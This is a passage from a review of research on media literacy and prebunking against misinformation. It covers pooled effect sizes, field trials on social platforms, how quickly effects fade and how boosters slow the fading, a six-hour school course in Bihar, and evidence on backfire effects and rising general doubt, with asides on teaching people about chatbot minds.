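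A media literacy lesson usually teaches general habits, such as checking who published a story and whether other outlets report it. It need not include a warning or a weakened example. In practice, media literacy and prebunking overlap, and some researchers count prebunking as a kind of media literacy teaching.

### Pooled results

Jeong, Cho and Hwang's (2012) meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions*, combined the results of 51 media literacy programmes and found an average effect of d = 0.37. But that average combines measures of people's media knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, so it cannot show whether people who learned more also acted differently.

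Newer meta-analyses separate some of these outcomes. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) covered 49 experiments with 81,155 people. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) covered 42 prebunking studies with 42,530 people, and *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covered 40 studies with 85,373 people. The table gives their average effects as d, with improvements shown as positive numbers.

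| | Less belief in false claims | Better discernment | Less sharing of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (media literacy) | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Lu and colleagues (prebunking) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 (not significant) |
| *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* | 0.35 | not reported | 0.23 |

The figures for belief are fairly close, at about a third of a standard deviation, but those for discernment differ widely, at d = 0.20 and d = 0.76. At d = 0.20, the average person who took the lesson tells true from false better than 58 percent of those who did not. At d = 0.76, the figure is 78 percent. Differences in participants and number of sessions may explain some of this gap. Huang and colleagues found larger effects among college students than among adults recruited online, and from several sessions than from one.

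The figure of 1.04 for sharing is hard to believe. It would mean that teaching changes what people share far more than what they believe, and large individual trials have found nothing like it. One extreme study can distort such an average. When Lu and colleagues left out one study, their own figure for sharing fell from 0.35 to 0.12.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined data from 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that, without any lesson, people already rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). A gain of 0.20 looks modest beside that, although the two kinds of d are not strictly comparable. Pfänder and Altay conclude that most people have the skill to spot false news and may lack the motivation to use it. If so, more teaching would not address the main problem.

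### Recognising, believing and sharing

The five videos had smaller effects on outcomes less closely related to what they taught. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each video on about 1,080 Americans. Half watched the video, and the other half watched one about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown either in a version that used the technique taught in the video or in a neutral version. The researchers measured discernment as the difference between a person's ratings of the two kinds of post.

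Across the five videos, the average effect was d = 0.50 on recognising the technique, 0.21 on judging which posts were trustworthy, and 0.17 on willingness to share. The last two effects were less than half as large as the first, even though people answered all the questions within minutes of watching.

Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, found a similar pattern in a review of 80 media literacy experiments. Most lessons improved people's ability to detect misinformation, but their effects on outcomes such as attitudes were inconsistent. The researchers note that people can recognise a claim as false and still be influenced by it. This may also apply to the Würzburg students, who learned why voice assistants seem human but went on rating them about as alive as before.

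### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

In April 2017, Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries and printed them in newspapers. Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, call this campaign the world's largest in media literacy. They tested tips closely modelled on Facebook's in survey experiments around elections in the United States and India.

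People who read the tips rated false headlines as less accurate. Their ratings of mainstream headlines also fell, but by less, so the gap between the two widened by 26.5 percent in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5 percent in a highly educated online sample in India. Roozenbeek and colleagues put the effect of such tips on detecting false headlines at d = 0.20.

The tips were broadly ineffective in a rural Indian sample, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. An hour-long media literacy lesson in India also failed to improve discernment. A campaign written for people who read a lot of online news may mean little to people who don't, and lessons written as if everyone has used a chatbot could likewise mean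 little to people who haven't.

The tips came from a real campaign, but the researchers showed them to people who had agreed to take a survey. Facebook users could scroll past the tips, so the study did not test the campaign itself.

### Adverts on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested two of their videos in more realistic conditions, as skippable YouTube adverts that played before the video a user had chosen. They chose the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies, which had worked well in the earlier trials.

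Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a single question to some of the people who had watched at least 30 seconds of an advert. The question presented a headline and asked which technique it contained, with four possible answers. One headline, for example, presented better education and action on street crime as the only two choices. A comparison group with similar demographics answered the same questions without having seen the adverts. In total, 22,632 people answered. Of those who had seen an advert, half answered more than 18 hours later.

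For a difference between two percentages, researchers use an effect size called h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups. The result was h = 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. If half of the comparison group had answered correctly, h = 0.09 would mean that 54.5 percent of viewers did, or about one extra correct answer for every 22 viewers. The effect ranged from 0.21 for the headline about schools and crime to 0.01 for one about an airline's "heartwarming" treatment of its passengers.

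At about five cents a view, each additional correct answer cost roughly $1.10, which is cheap for any kind of teaching. But only 967,000 of the roughly 5.4 million people who were shown the video adverts on YouTube watched for at least 30 seconds. If those who skipped learned nothing, the average gain across everyone shown an advert was less than one percentage point.

The true effect could be even smaller, because people who choose not to skip an educational advert may already be more patient or more interested in the subject than the comparison group. Every headline in the test contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had simply become quicker to suspect manipulation would also have scored better.

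### The same video in five settings

Researchers have tested the video about emotional language in many settings, which makes it especially useful for judging how well laboratory results carry over. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed it to people scrolling through an imitation social network, where they could like or share posts as usual. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-second version as an advert on Twitter (now X).

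| Setting | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online study, straight after the video | Recognising the technique | d = 0.49 (0.67 when repeated) |
| Online study, straight after the video | Willingness to share | d = 0.21 (0.34 when repeated) |
| YouTube, within a day | Recognising the technique | h = 0.05 |
| Imitation feed with only posts written to test this technique | Sharing | d = 0.16 |
| Imitation feed with other invented posts, or with real ones | Sharing | no reliable effect |
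| Twitter | Posting and retweeting | no meaningful change |

The effect on recognition was about a tenth as large on YouTube as in the online study. Part of that drop comes from measurement, because the online study averaged ten ratings, which contain less random noise than the single answer collected on YouTube, so the same amount of learning produces a larger effect size. The YouTube viewers had also had most of a day to forget the video. Even so, a public campaign would face these same conditions.

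The imitation feed is more revealing because participants had to notice manipulation without being asked to look for it. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing only when every post in the feed came from the set written to test the technique covered in the video. The effect disappeared when Wang and colleagues mixed in posts that used other techniques or filled the feed with real tweets, even though participants could not skip the video and carried on scrolling straight afterwards.

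At least one test of this kind has succeeded. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) tested a prebunking lesson on 2,430 people in Britain, using an imitation feed with real misinformation posts. The lesson reduced engagement with misinformation more than labelling posts as false did. It differed from the lesson in the failed test, so the two results need not conflict. Whether prebunking transfers to a feed may depend on the form it takes.

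Someone talking to a chatbot is more like a person scrolling through a feed than a person answering questions about a manipulation technique. A user who could explain in a classroom why a chatbot's warmth doesn't prove it has feelings may never think of that lesson when the chatbot writes that it missed them.

The Twitter trials could not settle whether prebunking changes behaviour on a real platform. The researchers listed 967,640 accounts that followed people whose posts had been flagged as misinformation, and targeted them with either the prebunking video or an unrelated one. In the first trial, about 0.47 percent of posts with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. But Twitter matched its adverts only loosely to the list, and the researchers estimated that about 7.5 percent of the people on it saw either video, so any effect would have been very hard to detect.

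Roozenbeek and colleagues blame the null result mainly on this problem. They also argue that the effect on sharing was always likely to be small, because few people meet all the conditions for a lesson to change what they share. The lesson has to reach someone who will see misleading content before the lesson fades, and who would otherwise have shared it by mistake rather than out of political loyalty.

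### How far can these results be trusted?

Critics object that many trials test people on nearly the same thing they have just learned. Someone who watches a video about false dichotomies and then identifies false dichotomies has learned something, but perhaps not how to resist misinformation. The designers can reply that their test posts covered different subjects from the videos, and that people's judgments of trustworthiness also improved. In a repeat of one trial, Roozenbeek and colleagues varied the order of the questions, and willingness to share improved even when people were asked about it before any mention of manipulation. This counters the suspicion that the questions themselves prompted the improvement, but it doesn't address the results from the imitation feed.

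Participation is another weakness, because people in the online trials were paid to watch. Van der Linden and colleagues, several of whom design prebunking lessons, acknowledge that people have to opt in and that field tests are scarce. Only 15 percent of the experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed took place in the field.

The averages may also be too high because studies that found little or no effect went unpublished. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in the results for belief in false claims, but not in those for discernment. When they used a statistical method that estimates and adds the missing studies, the effect on belief fell from 0.36 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. Registering a study's plan in advance makes a disappointing result harder to hide, but researchers had done this for only 27.5 percent of the experiments in the review by Droog and colleagues.

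The meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues also has more basic problems. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, checked it against the original studies. They concluded that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the figure for belief should have been excluded, mostly because they measured something else. They also found implausible sample sizes and data from the wrong experimental groups. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, clarified their description of the methods. Until someone redoes the analysis, its averages are rough indications at best.

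Much of the evidence also comes from people who developed the lessons. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between studies by van der Linden's team and those by other researchers in the effect on belief in false claims. If anything, the team's results were smaller (0.29 against 0.41). That is reassuring, but the comparison does not cover discernment, the more important outcome. Van der Linden is an author of all 12 studies behind the discernment average.

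Other studies have found less benefit. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helped people tell true from false Indian headlines. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about judging accuracy slightly improved people's judgment of false statements against climate action (an effect of 0.11), but not of the three other kinds of statement tested.

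Two recent meta-analyses reach opposite conclusions about discernment, the ability to tell true from false information. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual answers from 30,530 people in 30 experiments and found that prebunking and media literacy training made people readier to call things false but did not improve their discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that prebunking games and videos did improve discernment, without making people more suspicious in general. Two of the coauthors, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, also worked on the YouTube videos.

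The critics are not neutral either, since Gordon Pennycook, who worked with Wang on the imitation feed, helped develop a competing method that reminds people to think about accuracy. The designers deserve credit for publishing their own failure on Twitter. The two meta-analyses could both be partly right, because one included general media literacy training and the other covered only games and videos. Current evidence makes it plausible, but not secure, that a short lesson improves discernment by about d = 0.2 immediately afterwards, and there is no good reason to expect a single lesson about chatbot minds to do better.

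## How quickly do the effects fade?

A short lesson usually loses much of its effect within a month, and the effect can disappear within two days if people never practise what they learned. The effects of longer courses may last longer. In Bihar, India, pupils who took a six-hour course on misinformation were still better at spotting false stories four months later.

Researchers have not yet measured how quickly people return to their earlier beliefs about chatbot minds after a lesson, so the evidence again comes from research on misinformation. But Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026) note in *Rhyme or reason* that little is known about how well traditional media literacy lessons work in the longer term.

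### Text, game and video

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements, from five experiments with 11,759 Americans. The researchers gave people a prebunking lesson as a text, a game or a video, and tested them immediately, about ten days later or about a month later.

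The text was about the scientific consensus on climate change. Shortly before the test, everyone read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about it. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97 percent). On the first day, the average estimate was 92 percent among people who had read the text and 80 percent among those who had not.

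Players of the game, *Bad News*, rated how reliable misleading social media posts seemed. Viewers of the video, a 30-second version of the one on emotional language, again rated ten posts with manipulative or neutral wording. The table gives each lesson's effect (d) relative to people who had no lesson.

| Lesson | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
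| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 |

The game's effect may not have faded completely. After nine days, the margin of error around the estimated effect ran from about zero to 0.5. Nearly half of the participants due for testing after a month dropped out, which left small groups.

These figures also don't show that text is the best format, because the lessons taught different things. The text taught one fact and participants were tested on that fact, while the game taught six techniques that players then had to recognise in unfamiliar posts. Maertens and colleagues suggest that specific content is easier to remember and recognise later.

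Lessons about chatbots would differ in the same way. Teaching people that most experts doubt current systems are conscious conveys a single fact about expert opinion, much as the climate lesson did, and the effect might fade at a similar rate. Noticing the design features that make a chatbot seem to care is a broader skill, closer to what the game taught.

### Does the fading slow down?

The half-life of an effect is the time it takes to shrink by half. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, its half-life h is

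h = t × ln 2 / ln(d₁ / d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effects at the start and end of a period of t days. For the text lesson, the first 8 days give

h = 8 × 0.693 / ln(0.739 / 0.384) ≈ 8 days

and the next 21 days give

h = 21 × 0.693 / ln(0.384 / 0.281) ≈ 47 days.

The effect therefore fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. If the half-life had stayed at 8 days, only about 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, a quarter of what the researchers found.

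Maertens and colleagues compare the decay to an exponential forgetting curve. They are right that most of the loss comes early. But an exponential curve has a constant half-life, so no exponential curve passes through all three of these averages. The margins of error are wide enough that a constant half-life of about 20 days is still possible.

This makes any forecast beyond a month very uncertain. If the 47-day half-life continued, the effect six months after the lesson would be about 0.03, which is close to nothing. But the three averages also fit a curve that keeps flattening,

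d = 0.74 × (t + 1)^(−0.29),

where t is the number of days since the lesson. This curve gives 0.39 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29, almost exactly as observed, and predicts about 0.16 after six months. The two forecasts differ by a factor of five, and the data can't show which is better because they stop at 29 days.

One peer reviewer of the study objected to calling a month "long-term" and to comparing the lessons with vaccines, some of which work for decades. The researchers replied in the published *Peer Review File* that memory research uses "long-term" for anything longer than a few seconds. They kept the word in their title but added a warning that prebunking generally protects people less, and for less time, than a medical vaccine.

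### Taking a test makes the lesson last

The video's effect appears to have lasted best, with about three quarters of it remaining after a month. But all the video's viewers had also rated posts on the first day, which gave them practice using what they had just learned.

Taking a test straight after a prebunking video may matter more than the video itself. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested people 48 hours after they watched one. Viewers were still better than the comparison group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones if they had also taken a test straight after the video (d = 0.42), but not if they hadn't (d = 0.01). A second experiment, with a game, gave very similar results and suggested that the first test works by strengthening memory of the lesson.

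The other video experiments by Maertens and colleagues support this. When they tested separate groups at each stage, so that nobody had practised earlier, the video's effect stopped being significant within two weeks. The text and game experiments also used separate groups for people who had the lesson, so practice does not explain how long those effects lasted.

The figure of 0.23 after a month is therefore too optimistic for a public campaign, because it comes from people who watched a video and immediately applied it to ten posts. Hardly anyone does that after seeing an advert. Schools can easily add that practice. After a lesson on how chatbots work, a teacher could show the class some chatbot messages and ask what each one is evidence of.

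### Forgetting, or losing interest?

McGuire's original theory of prebunking emphasised motivation. A warning makes people feel that someone may try to mislead them, so they prepare to argue back. If that is the whole explanation, the effect should fade as the sense of threat wears off. The effect may instead fade because people forget what they learned.

Maertens and colleagues combine these ideas in a memory-motivation model, which also appears in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022). According to the model, motivated people learn more from a lesson, but how long it protects them depends largely on what they remember.

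To test the model, the researchers quizzed participants on the lesson's content and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. With all three formats, people who remembered more resisted misinformation better, and memory was a stronger predictor than motivation. Among people who played the game, motivation had no significant direct effect and was linked to resistance only through memory.

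These links are correlations, so they can't establish that forgetting causes the decay. An attentive person may both remember a lesson and judge posts carefully, even if the memory doesn't affect the judgment. Researchers can test this better with boosters (later repetitions or reminders), because they can randomly assign who receives one.

### What a reminder should contain

In the text experiment, some people reread the whole lesson about eight days later. At 29 days, their estimates of the scientific consensus were about 9 percentage points higher than those of people who had never read it (an effect size of 0.48), compared with about 5 points higher for people who had read it once (0.28). The second reading probably helped, but the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant.

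The booster for the game was a new five-minute version. It improved players' memory of the original game (d = 0.54 compared with playing once) but had no significant effect on their ratings of misleading posts after a month.

The video experiment compared several boosters. Nine days after the first video, viewers saw either an unrelated video, the original again, a new video that only warned them about manipulation, or a new one that explained the technique without the warning. The table shows the effect 29 days after the first video, as d and as a share of the original effect of 0.295.

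| Second video | Effect after 29 days | Share of original effect | Share given by Maertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.230 | 78% | 78% |
| Original again | 0.250 | 85% | about 86% |
| Warning only | 0.258 | 87% | about 86% |
| Explanation only | 0.440 | 149% | 100% |

The researchers' percentages agree with their effect sizes except in the last row. They describe the explanation-only booster as preserving 100 percent of the original effect, but the effect was one and a half times its first-day size. All these percentages are approximate, because the first-day figure comes from 5,703 people and the later ones from the 2,220 who completed every stage.

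Repeating only the warning added little. This fits the memory-motivation model, since the warning improved neither viewers' memory of the lesson nor their motivation. John Banas, another reviewer, doubted that repeating the warning alone could have worked, because people who feel threatened still need something to think about.

The explanation-only booster did much better. Seeing the original video again hardly helped people recognise manipulative posts, even though it also contained the explanation and improved memory slightly more than the explanation-only booster did (d = 0.33 against 0.27). Perhaps viewers thought harder about a new explanation than about one they had already seen, or the difference between the two boosters may be partly chance. Like the result for the game, the video result suggests that remembering a lesson is not enough to make people use it.

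Teachers who want a lesson to last would do better to revisit the explanation than to repeat the warning. A few weeks later, for example, they could ask pupils to explain in their own words why a chatbot might write that it missed someone.

It is less clear how long boosters can sustain an effect. In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the effects of prebunking last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. Maertens and colleagues told their reviewers that more than five boosters would very likely make the effects last many months, but nobody in their experiments received more than one.

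*One Dose Is Not Enough* (2023), a study of the World Health Organization's "mythbuster" graphics about COVID-19, found that the graphics did less good when people saw misinformation afterwards. Someone who uses a companion chatbot every evening may keep receiving messages that seem to contradict what an AI literacy campaign taught them, so the lesson's effect could fade faster than it would through forgetting alone.

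### An Instagram advert with no sign of fading

One campaign on a real social network appears to contradict this. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. They later asked users which technique an invented headline used. Between one and ten days after the advert, 59.6 percent of viewers answered correctly, compared with 38.2 percent of a comparison group. Five months later the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 percent, so the gap had not shrunk.

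The researchers suggest that the effect lasted because a video about a single technique is easy to remember. Existing differences between the groups are a more likely explanation, because the advert's effect on recognition (h = 0.43) was more than eight times that of the YouTube advert about the same technique. Instagram did not allow the researchers to assign users fully at random, and they polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video. As on YouTube, these viewers may have been better at the task from the start, and that advantage would not fade in five months.

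The poll was also weak. It had one question with two possible answers, and only about 1 percent of users responded. The comparison group scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the question misled many people. The follow-up probably reached different users, so it can't measure what any individual remembered.

### Six hours of lessons in Bihar

The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from a much longer course. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with a state government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state. The trial randomly assigned 583 villages, with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18, to a course on misinformation or one in conversational English.

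Both courses had four 90-minute sessions, spread over 14 weeks. In the misinformation course, pupils learned what misinformation is, how their own biases can mislead them and how to check a source. They also acted out conversations with relatives who believed false claims. Pupils had homework between sessions, and each session began with a review of earlier ones. The teachers used examples about health and avoided politics.

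In the weeks after the course, the researchers asked pupils to judge eight health claims, six of which had not come up in class. Pupils from villages given the misinformation course were better at telling true claims from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations. This average includes pupils who missed sessions, and only about half attended all four.

The researchers phoned 2,059 of the pupils about four months after the course, and the effect was still 0.26. Given the margin of error, the effect may not have faded at all or may have shrunk by nearly half. Comparing this fading with the one-month figures for short lessons favors the course, because its first survey took place up to several weeks after the last session, when any rapid early loss would already have happened.

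Pupils were just as good at judging political stories (0.31), although the course had not covered politics. The stories had spread during India's 2024 general election, which took place between the two surveys, so pupils had probably met a lot of new misinformation since the course. The course's effect lasted despite this. Soon after the course, pupils had also been slightly more doubtful of true health claims, but this was no longer detectable at four months.

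Pupils did no better on questions about the definitions of the biases they had studied. They seem to have kept the habit of checking claims while forgetting the theory behind it. Maertens and colleagues tested recall of a lesson's content, so their quizzes may have missed this kind of learning.

Parents and guardians of pupils in the misinformation course also benefited, though they never attended. They were better at judging health claims by 0.27 standard deviations, an effect about as large as the one on the pupils themselves. That is surprising for a second-hand lesson, and the researchers did not find robust effects on the other things they asked parents about. They suggest that parents may have learned from homework and printed summaries. Homework about chatbots could similarly reach parents whose children use companion apps.

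The Bihar course succeeded where the hour-long lesson in India, which Badrinathan tested with 1,224 people in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, had failed. This suggests that a longer course is worth the extra effort, but the Bihar pupils also had specially recruited teachers, classmates to discuss the lessons with and the promise of a government certificate. Amar and colleagues found benefits only among pupils who attended at least two sessions, or at least three for most outcomes, but keener pupils probably attended more often, which could explain the difference. Making a video longer seems to achieve little, since Maertens and colleagues found that their 30-second video could work as well as the full version of nearly two minutes.

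Lessons about chatbot minds have so far been much shorter than the Bihar course, but a school could fit four sessions into a term. Adults are harder to reach. Schoenberger, reporting on the Bihar study in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes teaching people who have left school as an unsolved problem. The Bihar researchers' next study will also be in schools, in Brazil, where they plan to compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

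## Can teaching backfire?

Teaching rarely strengthens the false belief it is meant to correct. It is more likely to make people doubt true claims as well as false ones, or to make them overconfident.

"Backfire" is a loose word that covers four effects, each needing its own evidence. People may hold the corrected belief more strongly than before. They may start to distrust true claims too. They may grow more confident without growing more accurate, or pick up the mistaken idea from the warning itself. Trials of AI lessons have produced signs of general distrust and of unearned confidence, but the other two effects are so far only fears. (Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also distress some users, which is a different kind of harm.)

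### When a correction strengthens the belief

The idea that corrections backfire comes largely from the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010). In 2005 they gave 130 students at an American university a mock news report in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the report also described an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the American invasion.

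In one study from Nyhan and Reifler's "When Corrections Fail", students read a news article about Iraq, and some versions included a correction saying that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 US invasion. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read no correction believed that Iraq had such weapons, compared with 64 percent of those who read one. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22 to 13 percent. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people reason towards the conclusion they prefer, so an unwelcome fact can lead them to argue against it. But only 33 of the students were conservatives, and the rise could have been half as large if two or three of them had answered differently. The paper reported that a correction strengthened a false belief in only two of its five studies.

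Larger tests failed to reproduce the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found none. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the study's corrections measurably improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. According to Poynter (2016), an earlier version of the study found backfire on one of 36 issues, Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when the correction was phrased more simply. In 2020, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that backfire effects are not robust.

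Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* advises people to keep correcting false beliefs, because backfire happens only occasionally. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a pooled analysis in which some lessons seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking, but the results varied so much that a few studies could have shown this effect by chance. Checking specific claims worked better than encouraging people to be sceptical in general.

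If a lesson about chatbots ever backfires in this way, it will probably be among people who love a companion chatbot, because they would be hearing something unwelcome about their relationship. In the trials so far, neither Chen and colleagues' machine video nor the Würzburg modules measurably raised mind attribution. But those trials did not set out to recruit people with strong attachments, so they don't rule out a backfire in that group.

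### Doubting true claims along with false ones

A person can catch more false claims either by getting better at telling true from false or by calling more claims false. The second way also leads them to reject more true claims.

Signal detection theory treats people's ability to tell a signal from noise separately from their readiness to report one. According to the psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, it grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. An operator who reports every blip never misses an aircraft but raises many false alarms. A more cautious operator raises fewer false alarms but misses more aircraft, though both may be equally good at telling aircraft from noise.

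Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, apply two measures from this theory to news. Sensitivity, written d′, corresponds to discernment, and is a different quantity from the effect size d. Response bias, written c, is the general tendency to accept or reject claims. If H is the share of true claims that people believe and F is the share of false claims they believe, then

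d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative c means that people lean towards believing what they read.

Suppose that before a lesson, people believe 80 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. Afterwards they believe 65 percent and 45 percent. Sensitivity falls from 0.842 − 0.253 ≈ 0.59 to 0.385 − (−0.126) ≈ 0.51.

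| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed | 80% | 65% |
| False claims believed | 60% | 45% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.55 | −0.13 |

Suppose a class believes 80 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones before a lesson, and 65 and 45 percent afterward. A researcher who reported only the false claims would announce a success, because belief in them fell by 15 points. But belief in the true claims fell just as much, so the class has become more doubtful without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Sensitivity, the statistical measure of that ability, even falls a little. The difference is still 20 points, but 60 and 80 percent are farther apart along the horizontal axis of a bell curve than 45 and 65 percent.

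How much harm a lesson does by making people more doubtful in general depends on what they read. If half of the claims they see are false, they judge 60 out of 100 correctly both before and after the lesson. If only 10 in 100 are false, the number they judge correctly drops from 76 to 64. Most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a general rise in doubt could do more harm than good. People also tend to be too doubtful already. In 203 of the 303 results that Pfänder and Altay collected, participants made more errors on true news than on false news.

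In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found that efforts to counter misinformation can also make people doubt true statements. Their trial included 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two Facebook-style posts containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or a news report about misinformation, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale. Americans who saw fact-checks that named the source of a false claim rated false statements 0.35 points lower than the control group did (d ≈ 0.41), but they also rated true ones 0.11 points lower (d ≈ 0.16).

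The media literacy results from Hoes and colleagues are less alarming than their paper's title suggests. Tips for spotting fake news, like those Facebook used, slightly reduced Americans' belief in false statements and did not significantly increase doubt about true ones in the United States or Poland. The researchers also wrote tips for spotting political bias, which they hoped would avoid creating general distrust, but these increased doubt about true statements in both countries and did little to change Americans' belief in false ones. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, and all the American effects had disappeared a week later. The researchers declared in an *Author Correction* that Meta, Facebook's owner, helped fund the study.

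### Does prebunking improve discernment?

Researchers have argued most about this side effect in connection with prebunking games. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Players had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could treat each point in turn as the cutoff between "true" and "false". For each cutoff, they plotted the share of true headlines rated above it against the share of false ones. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake.

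Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed a *Bad News* experiment with the true headlines included and found that players had become more likely to call headlines false, but were no better at telling true from false at any stage. The original team had shown people 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and left the true ones out of the main analysis. Its results suggested lasting protection because players rated the false headlines as less reliable for up to 13 weeks. Among 1,771 people who played *Go Viral!*, the ability to tell true from false barely improved (area under the curve rose from 0.89 to 0.90), while the shift towards answering "false" was larger (d = 0.27).

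Three true headlines are too few for a reliable measurement. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes how four teams repeated an earlier trial with many more true tweets. In all four repeats, players believed fewer false tweets, but their belief in true tweets fell by the same or nearly the same amount.

Two early studies had found better discernment after *Bad News*, but both had design problems. In one, the true headlines were so well known that people already rated them near the top of the scale, so doubt had more effect on the ratings of the invented headlines. The other, in India, found a sizeable gain (d = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave half of their 150 Indian participants the sets in the opposite order, the gain disappeared. So did the shift towards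 doubt, which suggests that the game doesn't reliably make people more doubtful either.

The designers of these lessons took the criticism seriously. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), which Maertens, van der Linden and Roozenbeek co-wrote, tested a remedy in which exercises tell players whether they judged correctly. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of one experiment with 2,558 people. After the game alone, discernment did not improve, and people shifted towards answering "false" (d = 0.35). With the exercises, the shift was less than half as large (d = 0.16), and discernment improved very slightly (d = 0.06).

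The designers' fullest reply is Simchon and colleagues' analysis of 33 experiments, in which both games and videos improved discernment without increasing general doubt. Stafford finds it persuasive but points out that all the data came from the designers' own research group. If the headlines the group invented shared a flaw, such as signs of manipulation that real misinformation lacks, it would affect all 33 experiments. Stafford also counts the trial by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against prebunking, which is a stretch because they tested fact-checks, tips and news reports.

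Other pooled results don't settle the question. Lu and colleagues found that prebunking raised belief in true information (d = 0.20), the opposite of what general distrust would produce. But Loughnan and colleagues calculated that studies with about 41 percent of the weight in that average had measured something other than belief in true information. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which found more doubt and no better discernment, also found that feedback made no significant difference. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them more doubtful, which again suggests that motivation is the main obstacle.

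Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that the tests cause some of the distrust, because participants who see mostly false items may come to expect falsehoods. They also argue that a little doubt about a true but sensational headline may be healthy. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the four teams found no improvement in discernment.

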